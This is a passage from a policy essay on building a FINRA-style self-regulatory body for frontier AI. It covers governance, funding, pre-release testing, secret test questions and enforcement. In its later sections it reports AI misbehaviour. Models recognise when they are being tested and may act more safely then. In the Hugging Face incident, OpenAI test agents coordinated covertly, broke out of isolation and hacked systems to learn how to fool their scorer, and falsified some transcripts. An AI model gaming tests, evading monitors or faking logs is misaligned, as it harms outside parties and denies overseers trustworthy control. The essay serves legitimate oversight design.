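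To find independents whom the industry respects, Thomas would have a nominating committee with an independent majority propose each candidate, who would then need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. The supervisor could veto a successful candidate. This process would keep out cranks and party loyalists, but it would also let the industry reject its toughest critics.

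The industry could also win control by blocking replacements for independent governors. If a board had eight independents and six industry governors, and the industry governors refused every replacement when two independents' terms ended, the board would be tied at six each. The simplest solution is to let departing governors stay until their successors take office, as FINRA's rules allow for elected governors. The statute could also seat the nominating committee's candidate automatically after, say, 90 days.

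### Terms and the first appointments

Thomas wants board members to serve staggered terms of more than four years and to be removable only by the board itself, so that no president could change its direction quickly. FINRA's governors serve three-year terms, so every seat comes up at least once during a presidential term. If an AI body had nine independent members serving six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years, only six seats would normally come up in four years. An administration that vetoed candidates until it got ones it liked could still influence most of the board, but doing so would take longer and be more obvious.

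There are no sitting independents to approve the first ones. Thomas suggests that Congress could name the first group in the statute or create a selection committee with members from the industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Naming the governors in the statute would give them the clearest authority, but the choice of names might become part of the bargaining over the bill. A committee could consider more candidates but might settle on people nobody objects to. Either way, the first governors would need terms of different lengths, such as two, four and six years for three groups, so that they don't all leave together.

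SAFA would begin without such a procedure unless its three founding companies adopted one voluntarily, and a chief executive they chose would strongly influence everyone hired afterwards.

### Member fees, a computing levy or public money

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who pay for their own evaluation to bond issuers who pay for their own credit ratings. The comparison fits voluntary review better than mandatory review. A bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, and a developer could leave a voluntary body. If the law required all developers to pay one body, none could leave, but a large company could still lobby to cut the body's budget.

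Under Thomas's levy, computing suppliers would pass the cost on to their customers, so anyone running foreign or open-weight models on American infrastructure would also contribute. Some of the largest suppliers, including Google, also build frontier models, so the levy would weaken developers' influence over the regulator's funding but not end it.

A levy on purchases of computing power would also be unfair to companies that rent it. A start-up pays a cloud company for every hour it uses, while a company with its own data centres may never receive a bill for its training runs. The law would therefore have to put a value on the computing that companies do in-house, perhaps at the price others pay to rent the same chips.

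Public money would free the body from the industry but expose it to annual budget fights in Congress. The SEC wants to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trading database, and plans to fund it with money appropriated by Congress, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The database's operating costs had grown to nearly $250 million a year, and a federal appeals court had thrown out its funding arrangement. The dispute suggests that an industry levy needs precise terms in the statute, or the companies will challenge it in court.

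Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral, non-industry money should pay for deciding what counts as safe and properly tested, while industry money should pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the most important decisions at a modest cost. Based on Thomas's estimate of their pay, twenty senior engineers to write the standards would cost about $20 million a year. Private donors would also need checking, because some may own shares in developers.

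### An illustrative budget

The figures in this example are assumptions for a body that tests 30 models a year, except for the $1 million a year for each senior engineer, which comes from Thomas.

| Cost | Assumption | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 100 at $1 million | 100 |
| Other staff | 150 at $300,000 | 45 |
| Computing for tests | 1,000 chips for 30 days per model, at $2 per chip-hour | 43 |
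| Offices, security and other costs | Lump sum | 22 |
| **Total** | | **210** |

This is about a sixth of FINRA's operating budget. The levy rate depends on how much computing spending Congress counts. It would be 0.42% on $50 billion a year, 0.21% on $100 billion and 0.07% on $300 billion. The estimate for test computing is the least certain, because tests of models that work for days on their own can be expensive. If test computing cost ten times as much, the total would be about $600 million, and the rate on $100 billion would still be only 0.6%.

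The choice of funding would matter much more to a small company than to a large one. The table shows what a start-up spending $140 million on computing would pay towards the $210 million.

| Source of money | The start-up's annual payment | Who could put pressure on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fees from six members | $35 million | Any member |
| Levy of 0.21% on $100 billion of computing | $294,000 | The largest computing suppliers |
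| Public budget | Nothing directly | Congress and the White House |

Fees proportional to revenue would solve the start-up's problem, but the largest developer would pay the largest share and have the most influence. The levy looks like the best main source of funding, and public money could pay for writing the standards.

Thomas would put upper and lower limits on the levy in the statute. The supervisor would have to approve the budget, and the lower limit would prevent a hostile supervisor from underfunding the body. With limits of 0.1% and 0.4%, a levy on $100 billion of computing could raise between $100 million and $400 million. If an AI slump halved that spending, even the maximum rate would raise only $200 million, $10 million less than the body needs, so it would have to build a reserve in good years. Saving a year's costs over five years would add $42 million to the annual budget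 and raise the rate on $100 billion to about 0.25%.

### Secondments and jobs in the industry

One reason for making the body private is that it could pay salaries of $1 million, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The full-time staff would report to the board and, Thomas hopes, become loyal to the body. Engineers on secondment would remain employees of their companies and join the technical committees that draft the body's rules and keep its knowledge current.

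Those committees are the riskiest part of his plan, because dealers influenced the NASD's rules through specialist committees. The 1996 order let staff consult people in the industry but required them to prepare rule proposals themselves and deal fairly with everyone concerned. An AI body could likewise let seconded engineers explain what a test would cost or how a model might cheat on it, while permanent staff wrote the rule. No company should supply more than one member of a committee, and nobody should work on their own employer's models.

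Permanent staff may still hope to join a developer later, which could make them lenient. But a tester who finds a serious flaw that everyone else missed becomes more attractive to employers. The risk of leniency is greater for a manager who decides whether the flaw should delay a release, because a delay can cost a possible future employer a great deal of money.

A common safeguard is a waiting period before a former employee can join a company they have dealt with. Someone leaving a brokerage regulator would still have many possible employers, because there are thousands of brokers, but a tester who had worked on all six developers' models could not join any of them during the waiting period. Few engineers would accept that without compensation. If 15 of the 100 engineers left each year and the body paid each of them for six months of waiting, the payments would total $7.5 million a year,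 or less than 4% of the budget. It would cost less to apply the rule only to managers and to engineers who had tested the new employer's models in the past year.

People who come from developers may hold shares in their former employer worth far more than their salary. The body should require them to sell those shares, or bar them from working on that company's models if they cannot. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

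Thomas would also strengthen the position of safety staff inside the companies. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a joint committee that reports directly to the body's board, as technical experts in the electricity industry do at NERC. They might need a licence from the body to sign off on a model's tests. An officer who lost their job for refusing to approve a dangerous model would still have a qualification that other developers recognised. But the developer would pay the officer's salary, so the board should use the officers' warnings as extra information and have its own staff check the models.

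## Testing a model and deciding on its release

Pre-release testing is where an AI body can learn least from FINRA, because FINRA mostly polices conduct. But American finance has two pre-sale reviews, and an AI body could borrow some of their procedures.

### What finance checks before a sale

A company that sells shares to the public hires investment banks, known as underwriters, to find buyers. FINRA reviews what they charge. Under FINRA's *5110. Corporate Financing Rule*, underwriters must file their agreements within three business days of any filing with the SEC, and they cannot sell shares until FINRA states that it has no objection to the terms. The rule bans unfair or unreasonable terms, such as letting underwriters take more than 3% of the money raised for expenses they never account for.

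FINRA can therefore stop a sale, but only over the underwriters' terms, not because the company is a bad investment. In its notice on the rule, FINRA states that it "does not approve or disapprove an offering".

The SEC reviews the registration statement, in which the company describes its business, finances and risks. SEC staff send comments, and the company answers them or amends the document until staff have no more. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that the review does not guarantee that the disclosure is accurate, and that staff do not judge whether an investment suits anyone. A company that discloses that its gold mine will probably fail can therefore still sell shares in it.

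Disclosure protects investors because the people who could lose money are the ones who read the warning. It would not protect someone who falls ill from a pathogen that a model helped to make, because that person never had a warning to read. An AI body would itself have to judge how dangerous a model is, and neither financial review includes a method for doing so.

Under U.S. law, a company's registration statement for a share sale takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes, and an amendment usually restarts the count. The SEC can refuse or suspend the statement only if it is incomplete or inaccurate. Most companies give up the automatic date so that they don't sell shares while the SEC still has questions. Automatic release would be a worse default for AI models, because nobody can recall open weights once they are published, whereas the SEC can halt a share sale.

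FINRA also exempts experienced companies from filing. A company qualifies, for example, if it has reported to the SEC for 36 months and outside investors hold at least $150 million of its voting shares. An AI body could similarly skip the full review for a small update to a model it had already cleared. It should not exempt a developer for its good record, because the safety of one model is weak evidence that a later, more capable one will be safe.

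### From submission to appeal

The table sets Hassabis's essay beside Thomas's April article and its example of a biological-risk test.

| Step | Hassabis | Thomas | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Up to 30 days before release | Before release; the rules could set a minimum testing period | Which later changes need a new review |
| Access | Developers share the model | The developer submits test results | Whether testers get the weights, or a version without safeguards |
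| Tests | Cyber, biological and other grave risks; deception | A set series of further tests | How hard the testers must try |
| Threshold | Benchmark scores define a frontier model; no pass mark | A score triggers further tests; no definition of an inadequate result | The pass mark, and what to do in doubtful cases |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, once review is mandatory | Release, more safeguards or a block | When to allow staged access |
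| Appeal | None described | The supervisor has the final say | How to contest a secret test |

The body has to test the same model that customers will get. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before launch, and these changes can weaken its safeguards. FINRA makes underwriters explain any change to their filings, even after it has given its opinion. A developer could likewise submit one version for testing and report every later change. The body would repeat the relevant tests after further training, but not after the developer added a stricter filter on dangerous requests.

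Testers' access to the model is the biggest gap in both plans. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question the testers ask. Testers also need the model both with and without its safeguards, because testing only the safeguarded version cannot show them what a user who got round the safeguards could do.

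Testers who had the weights could run the model without the developer watching. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A reasonable compromise is to leave the weights in the developer's data centre, on machines that only the testers can use and that give the developer no record of the tests.

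The tests differ by risk. For cyber risk, testers can give the model a practice network and see how far it breaks in. Biological risk is harder to test because nobody should make a pathogen for the purpose. Testers can instead ask the model about difficult laboratory steps, or compare how well novices do harmless but similar work with and without it, which can take weeks. To test for deception, they can give the model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then check whether it breaks the rule and lies about it. Hassabis would also have the body check that developers watermark AI-generated images. Watermarking is good practice, but its absence does not justify withholding a model from release.

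Each score then needs a limit, but a score based on few attempts is imprecise. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is success in 25% of attempts, and a model succeeds in 12 of 40, or 30%. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. If it succeeded in 120 of 400 attempts, the range would shrink to between 26% and 35%, all of it above the limit. The rules should specify how many attempts a test requires and whether a model passes when the range includes the limit.

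A pass or fail verdict would be too crude for most results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favour a body that can limit access to dangerous systems, so its verdicts could include options between release and a ban. The table shows one way a body might choose among four verdicts when the danger is misuse.

| Test result | Closed model | Open-weight model |
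|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability is below the limit | Release | Release |
| Above the limit, but the safeguards work | Release with those safeguards | Hold, because users can remove them |
| Above the limit, safeguards fail, defenders would benefit | Staged access for selected defenders | The same, through the developer's servers only |
| Above the limit, safeguards fail, few would benefit | Hold | Hold |

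The Cato Institute suggests adding a provisional certificate for models with minor faults, with a deadline for fixing them. The table fits deception less well, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests does little about a model that lies to its own operator. A serious result for deception should therefore mean a hold until the developer has retrained the model.

The SEC's informal process is a good starting point for appeals. A company can ask staff to reconsider a comment at any time and can take the matter up to the division's director, without following a set procedure. Many disputes over an AI test would be technical, such as whether a tool had failed during the run, and the head of testing could settle them within days. Larger disputes would go to the supervisor and then to court. Some findings would be classified, so each developer would need a few people with security clearances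 to read the evidence against its model.

The SEC also publishes its comments and the company's replies, at least 20 business days after it finishes a review. An AI body could publish its verdicts and reasons on a similar schedule, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Developers could then see whether it treated their rivals the same way, which they could not do in June.

### Writing the tests and keeping them current

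If tests need replacing every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, a test revised at the pace of FINRA's slowest rule changes would be due for replacement twice more before the first revision took effect. A regulator therefore needs several procedures for different kinds of change.

| Change | Route |
|---|---|
| Replace questions that have leaked | The body acts at once and tells the supervisor |
| Add new tasks to an existing hacking test | Fast track: in force at once, and the supervisor has 60 days to suspend it |
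| Let models give novices more help with biology | Full procedure, with public comment and the supervisor's approval |
| Test for a danger that no existing test covers | The supervisor orders a draft by a set date and writes the test itself if none arrives |

Industry members could use the fast track to loosen a rule while appearing to tighten it. A model passes a test of dangerous abilities by scoring below a limit, so harder questions make the test easier to pass. Suppose the limit is 30%, and an older model scored 40% on the old questions but scores 25% on the new ones. The same model would now pass. To prevent this, the body should run a few older models on every new set of questions and adjust the limit to match.

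### Why the questions should be secret

The secret tests that Hassabis wants would prevent overfitting, in which a model trained on a test's questions does well on them without having the skill or good behaviour that the test is meant to measure. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could instead cheat by training the model to fail the exact questions that testers ask.

The audit firm KPMG is an example of what a regulated company may do with an advance copy. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG made improving its results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it.

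Sweet brought confidential PCAOB files to KPMG in 2015, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, what inspectors would focus on and how they chose audits to inspect. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG also had him pass the selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict future inspections.

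When Sweet's information ran out, he got more from Cynthia Holder, an inspector who later followed him to KPMG. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleged that a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then leaked inspection plans to Holder while he was looking for a job at KPMG. Once the partners had the 2016 list, they had staff revise the files of audits KPMG had already signed off on. Its inspection results improved substantially that year, though the audits were no better. The partners got the 2017 list too, but others in the firm found out and reported them before anyone changed the files.

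KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The same case covered cheating in KPMG's internal training exams. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, then passed with under 25% of answers correct. A developer that ran the body's tests on its own computers would have similar opportunities to cheat.

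The criminal cases failed because prosecutors had used the federal wire-fraud law, which protects property, and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that confidential regulatory information is not property under that law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge cleared Holder after she had served eight months in prison. The government dropped its cases against Wada and the senior partner. A law creating an AI body should make it a specific crime to leak the body's tests or use leaked ones, or the same gap would remain.

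The body could also limit the damage from leaked test questions. The PCAOB (2026) chooses some of the audits it inspects at random, so even a firm that knows the PCAOB's selection criteria cannot predict every audit it will inspect. An AI body could write 1,000 questions and draw 100 at random for each review. If one review's questions leaked, only about ten of them would appear in the next review. The testers could also compare a model's scores on leaked and unseen questions, and much higher scores on the leaked ones would suggest cheating.

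When test questions are secret, nobody outside the body can spot a bad one. The body can reduce this problem by publishing the limits, the methods and sample questions, and by showing a developer the questions that led to a hold. It would then have to retire those questions, but this is worthwhile because the developer needs to see a problem to fix it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that someone is testing it even if the questions stay secret. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. They scored each model on how reliably it rated a test record as more test-like than a real one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models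 the newest scored highest.

The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. There is some evidence that they think about it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. That figure is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and found the answer key.

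The evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. That gap could lead a testing body to clear a model it should have held back. But the most obviously dangerous episodes may also look most like tests, so the suspicion may not have caused the caution. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse to pour a chemical, then poured it anyway.

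Training can make this problem worse. After OpenAI trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims, they showed less covert behaviour but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore suggests that some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness was measured.

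A testing body can reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. It can use tools like the one from Li and colleagues to find and replace the tests that are easiest to recognise. It can also build tests from records of real work. If it has the weights, it can train the model to try its hardest at a dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. None of these measures guarantees that a model will behave the same way after release, so a clean result on deception deserves less trust than a clean result on hacking.

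Some tests can also no longer reliably measure the strongest models. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator that set a limit of 40 hours could not use those tasks to tell whether a model had crossed it.

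Longer tasks are expensive to prepare but affordable. If a body paid three experts $100 an hour to each complete 50 tasks of 40 hours as a comparison, it would spend $600,000, a small part of the $210 million budget estimated earlier. Timing is the harder problem, because the body must have the tasks ready before the models it will test with them arrive.

### How often a review would get it wrong

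Imperfect tests could lead the body to hold back more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it reviews 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and that its tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also lead it to hold 10% of safe ones. On average, it would hold 3.4 models a year, of which 1.6 would be dangerous and 1.8 safe, and it would miss two dangerous models every five years.

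Because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones, most decisions to hold back a model would be mistakes, even with tests that are right about nine times in ten. The next table shows how this result changes under different assumptions.

| Case | Dangerous models a year | Share caught | Safe models wrongly held | Missed a year | False holds a year | Share of holds justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
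| Starting case | 2 | 80% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Stricter limit | 2 | 95% | 30% | 0.1 | 5.4 | 26% |
| Looser limit | 2 | 60% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Models hide their abilities | 2 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Danger is rarer | 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Danger is more common | 6 | 80% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 77% |

Moving from the starting case to the stricter limit would stop an additional 0.3 dangerous models a year and add 3.6 false holds, or twelve for each additional dangerous model stopped. If a false hold cost a developer $100 million, the stricter limit would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than $1.2 billion of damage on average. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could easily do that much damage, while one that helped with ordinary credit card fraud probably would not. The limits for biological risk should therefore be stricter than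 those for minor cybercrime.

If the body held a model only when the model failed two independent tests, each as accurate as in the starting case, false holds would fall from 1.8 a year to about 0.2, but misses would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7. Real tests often make the same errors, so both changes would probably be smaller.

Nobody knows the true rates, and a new body would have no record to estimate them from. It could measure the share of dangerous models it catches by having another team secretly give some models a dangerous skill and checking how often its testers find it. The Cato Institute's proposal for evaluators to audit one another would help. In the starting case, the chance of going five years without a miss is only about 11%, so Congress should decide in advance how it would respond to one.

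### Is 30 days the right length?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the top model has led for a median of about seven weeks. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March and would lead for 49 days, until a rival overtook it on 19 April. A 30-day review would delay its launch to 31 March. If the rival did not have to wait, the model would lead for only 19 days, about 61% less.

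If the rival also had to wait 30 days, it would launch on 19 May and the first model would still lead for 49 days. The first developer therefore loses lead time because rivals skip the review. A wrongful hold would still hurt a developer under a mandatory scheme, because an extra 30 days would again cut its lead to 19 days.

Thirty days is arguably too long. Half of all leads are shorter than seven weeks, and some models would lose theirs entirely. Customers would wait a month for a better product, and so would the cyber defenders OpenAI worried about when it limited Sol. In the starting case above, 18 of the 20 delayed models would be safe. Developers also test their own models before launch, so a second month of testing may partly repeat the first.

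There is also a good case that 30 days is too short. The SEC, which checks only disclosure, generally takes up to 27 days to send its first comments and about two weeks for each later round, according to Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*. At that pace, an AI developer could hear about a problem three days before its planned launch, with no time to fix the model and have it retested. A study of novices in a laboratory could take the whole month by itself. Thomas adds that OpenAI has already cut its testing time under competitive pressure, which is one reason to set a minimum period as well as a maximum.

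Queues would add to the delay. Twenty 30-day reviews a year would mean an average of 1.6 models under review at a time, but developers tend to respond to each other's launches, and five models might arrive in the same fortnight. Over 900 registration statements piled up at the SEC during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, according to Mondaq. An industry-funded body could keep testing through a shutdown, but its supervisor might have to close, and short holds would then lapse because nobody could confirm them. Congress would need to let the few officials who confirm holds keep working during a shutdown.

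Starting tests earlier would largely answer both objections. The body could test an unfinished version while the developer was still running its own tests, learn the model's strengths, and keep the last 30 days for the final version. This would add little delay for a safe model and leave time to repair a dangerous one. It would also let the testers examine sooner a model that may already be doing harm inside the company. The body should have to name the result it is still investigating if it wants to extend a review beyond 30 days.

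## Inspecting developers and enforcing the rules

A review before release cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, often for hours or days. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator that tested only finished products would not have examined it.

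### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

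Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

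The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about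 OpenAI's own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, within days of its public release on 9 July, although CAISI had tested it beforehand. CAISI's review may still have been sound, because OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards it builds into its products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, but it suggests that a model that is fairly safe as a product can be dangerous in its developer's laboratory.

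### Models used only inside a company

Thomas's is the only 2026 plan that would clearly have applied to the research model. Hassabis ties review to release, and this model had no release date. He would encourage developers to keep strong internal security but not require it. Under Google's proposal, the FARO would verify before a release that a company had a plan for serious incidents, and an annual audit might have found, months later, that OpenAI had mishandled the June alert. It is not known what the Bessent plan would cover.

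Thomas would require internal models to pass safety evaluations before developers could use them. That rule alone would not have prevented the attack, which happened during an evaluation. His proposal to audit models at every stage, including training, is more useful here because auditors could have checked the test environment before OpenAI ran hacking tests in it. An AI body would run similar tests on every developer's strongest models, so the supervisor would have to inspect the body's test environment as strictly as developers' environments.

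The case for covering internal models rests on more than this one incident. Axios notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A developer has its newest model before anyone else, and may run it with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's own code and computers. If something goes wrong, outsiders such as Hugging Face bear much of the harm.

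Developers can reply that research depends on trying many models quickly, and that some of this research makes models safer. Fully reviewing every experiment would be impractical. If six developers each trained 40 experimental models a year, the body would have to do 240 reviews, eight times as many as in the budget example, and computing alone would cost about $346 million.

The body could instead approve the environments in which developers run their strongest models. A developer would register any internal model at least as capable as the best one it had released, and could run it only in an environment the body had inspected. OpenAI has since set a similar threshold for itself. It now requires monitoring the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol when it uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

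### What examiners would look at

Like FINRA, an AI body could examine developers both routinely and for cause. A for-cause examination might follow an incident, a tip from an employee or an unexplained jump in a model's abilities. Under Thomas's plan, the examiners would be separate from the staff who design the tests. The Cato Institute would give similar work to accredited evaluators, who could monitor models after release and audit how developers manage risk.

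With a dozen members, the body could examine every developer once a year, which FINRA cannot do with more than 3,000 members. But annual visits may be too rare. The first message between OpenAI's agents dates from 12 May and the attack began on 11 July, so one visit at a random time of year would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling between those dates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and an AI body could afford to station inspectors at the largest developers.

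The table lists what an examiner might check, and what there was to find at OpenAI before the attack.

| What to check | What was there to find |
|---|---|
| Security alerts and the response to them | The alert of 27 June, and the decision to let the evaluation continue |
| Activity on isolated test systems | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| Behaviour that training rewards | Credit for an answer that an agent had copied |
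| Coverage of monitoring | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these evaluations |
| Authority to stop a test | Rules that OpenAI later decided to make clearer |

Few of these faults would show up in the fixed set of documents that Google would give its auditors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

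METR's own investigation shows the limits of voluntary access, which an examiner with legal powers would not have to rely on. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could redact anything not already public. OpenAI was generous with its transcripts, and METR was satisfied that readers would know of any important redaction. But METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

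Examiners can study only the records a developer has kept, so the rules should require developers to keep logs of agents' actions and written reasoning, all test results including failures, security alerts, and the name of whoever allowed a test to continue. SEC rules require brokers to keep most of their records for three to six years. Full AI transcripts may be too large to keep that long, so the body might require developers to keep them for one year and summaries for longer.

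Those logs are not always reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. Developers should therefore store logs where their models cannot alter them, and examiners should compare the logs with network records. After the Madoff fraud, FINRA's reviewers similarly recommended checking brokers' data with banks.

### Incident reports, safety officers and whistleblowers

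FINRA gives brokers 30 days to report certain violations and serious complaints. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of these deadlines are too long for incidents involving AI agents that can attack a company in a weekend.

When a reporting deadline starts matters even more than how long it is. Suppose a developer had 72 hours to report that agents had escaped an isolated environment. If the period began when the company understood what had happened, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If it began with the first alert that staff looked into, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. A sensible rule would allow 24 hours when a model has reached someone else's systems and 72 hours when it has got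 past a barrier inside the company, both counted from when any employee notices.

The rule should cover incidents that did little damage. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton cited this case when explaining why his task force is considering mandatory reports. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the same fault in a more capable agent could do real harm.

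A developer may hesitate to report an incident if prosecutors will read the report. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Justice Department's task force will organise both criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. States may also add duties. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California has recommended ongoing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. Congress could encourage prompt reports by barring the body from fining a developer for an incident it reported on time, unless the developer had been reckless. Prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence.

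The licensed safety officers Thomas proposes would sign off on evaluations, which he says would make them personally accountable. They should sign before a dangerous test begins, and again before it continues after a serious alert. Under such a rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to risk their licence on 27 June to keep the evaluation running. The officer would still depend on engineers for information, and a company could use a junior officer as a scapegoat. The body should therefore be able to penalise executives who withhold information from an officer or overrule one. OpenAI has adopted a simpler safeguard. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

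Whistleblowers can report what an officer has missed or hidden. Thomas notes that FINRA created a whistleblower office after the Madoff fraud. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee, since perhaps half a dozen engineers know about a given fault and their employer could guess who had reported it. The law would have to protect people whose names the company knows, by cancelling confidentiality agreements that cover reports to the body and restoring any pay or shares lost in retaliation. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. On a $100 million fine, an award of $10 million to $30 million would be enough to compensate many engineers for a ruined career. These measures would not help if employees saw a problem but did not recognise its importance, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in May.

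### Sanctions and who imposes them

Thomas would leave examinations and lighter penalties to the SRO and reserve large fines and suspensions for the supervisor. The table uses the same division, except that the SRO can impose small fines and a short hold.

| Sanction | Typical reason | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | A borderline result | The SRO |
| Closer monitoring | A second late incident report | The SRO |
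| Fine | Missing records, or a false statement to examiners | The SRO up to a set amount, the supervisor above it |
| Suspension of a model | Release before the review is finished | The SRO for ten working days, then the supervisor |
| Exclusion from the market | Repeated defiance of suspensions | The supervisor, after a hearing |

A fine deters a developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the developer gains by breaking the rule. A public release is easy to detect, so taking away the revenue and adding a moderate penalty may be enough. Secret use of a strong model outside an approved environment is much harder to detect. If a developer saved $50 million that way and examiners caught one such case in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, far more than any fine FINRA imposed in 2025.

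### A release before the review is finished

Suppose a developer called Alder submits a closed model on 1 March for a 30-day review. A rival releases a strong model on 17 March, and Alder starts selling its own the next day, before the body has finished the biological tests. The model brings in $10 million a day.

The body's staff confirm that Alder is selling the model they are reviewing, and on Monday 22 March they suspend it for ten working days. They finish the tests on 31 March and find that, without a filter, the model gives novices too much help with pathogens. On 2 April the supervisor confirms the suspension until the filter is in place. Alder adds it, passes a retest and returns to the market on 20 April.

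Meanwhile, examiners find that Alder sold an unreviewed model for four days without its safety officer's signature. They offer a settlement in which Alder would give up the $40 million it earned, pay a further $20 million and accept closer monitoring for a year. Most cases would probably end with a settlement like this, because Thomas wants disputes to lead to remedies and would keep formal hearings for the few that can't be settled. But Alder refuses, blaming the body for testing too slowly.

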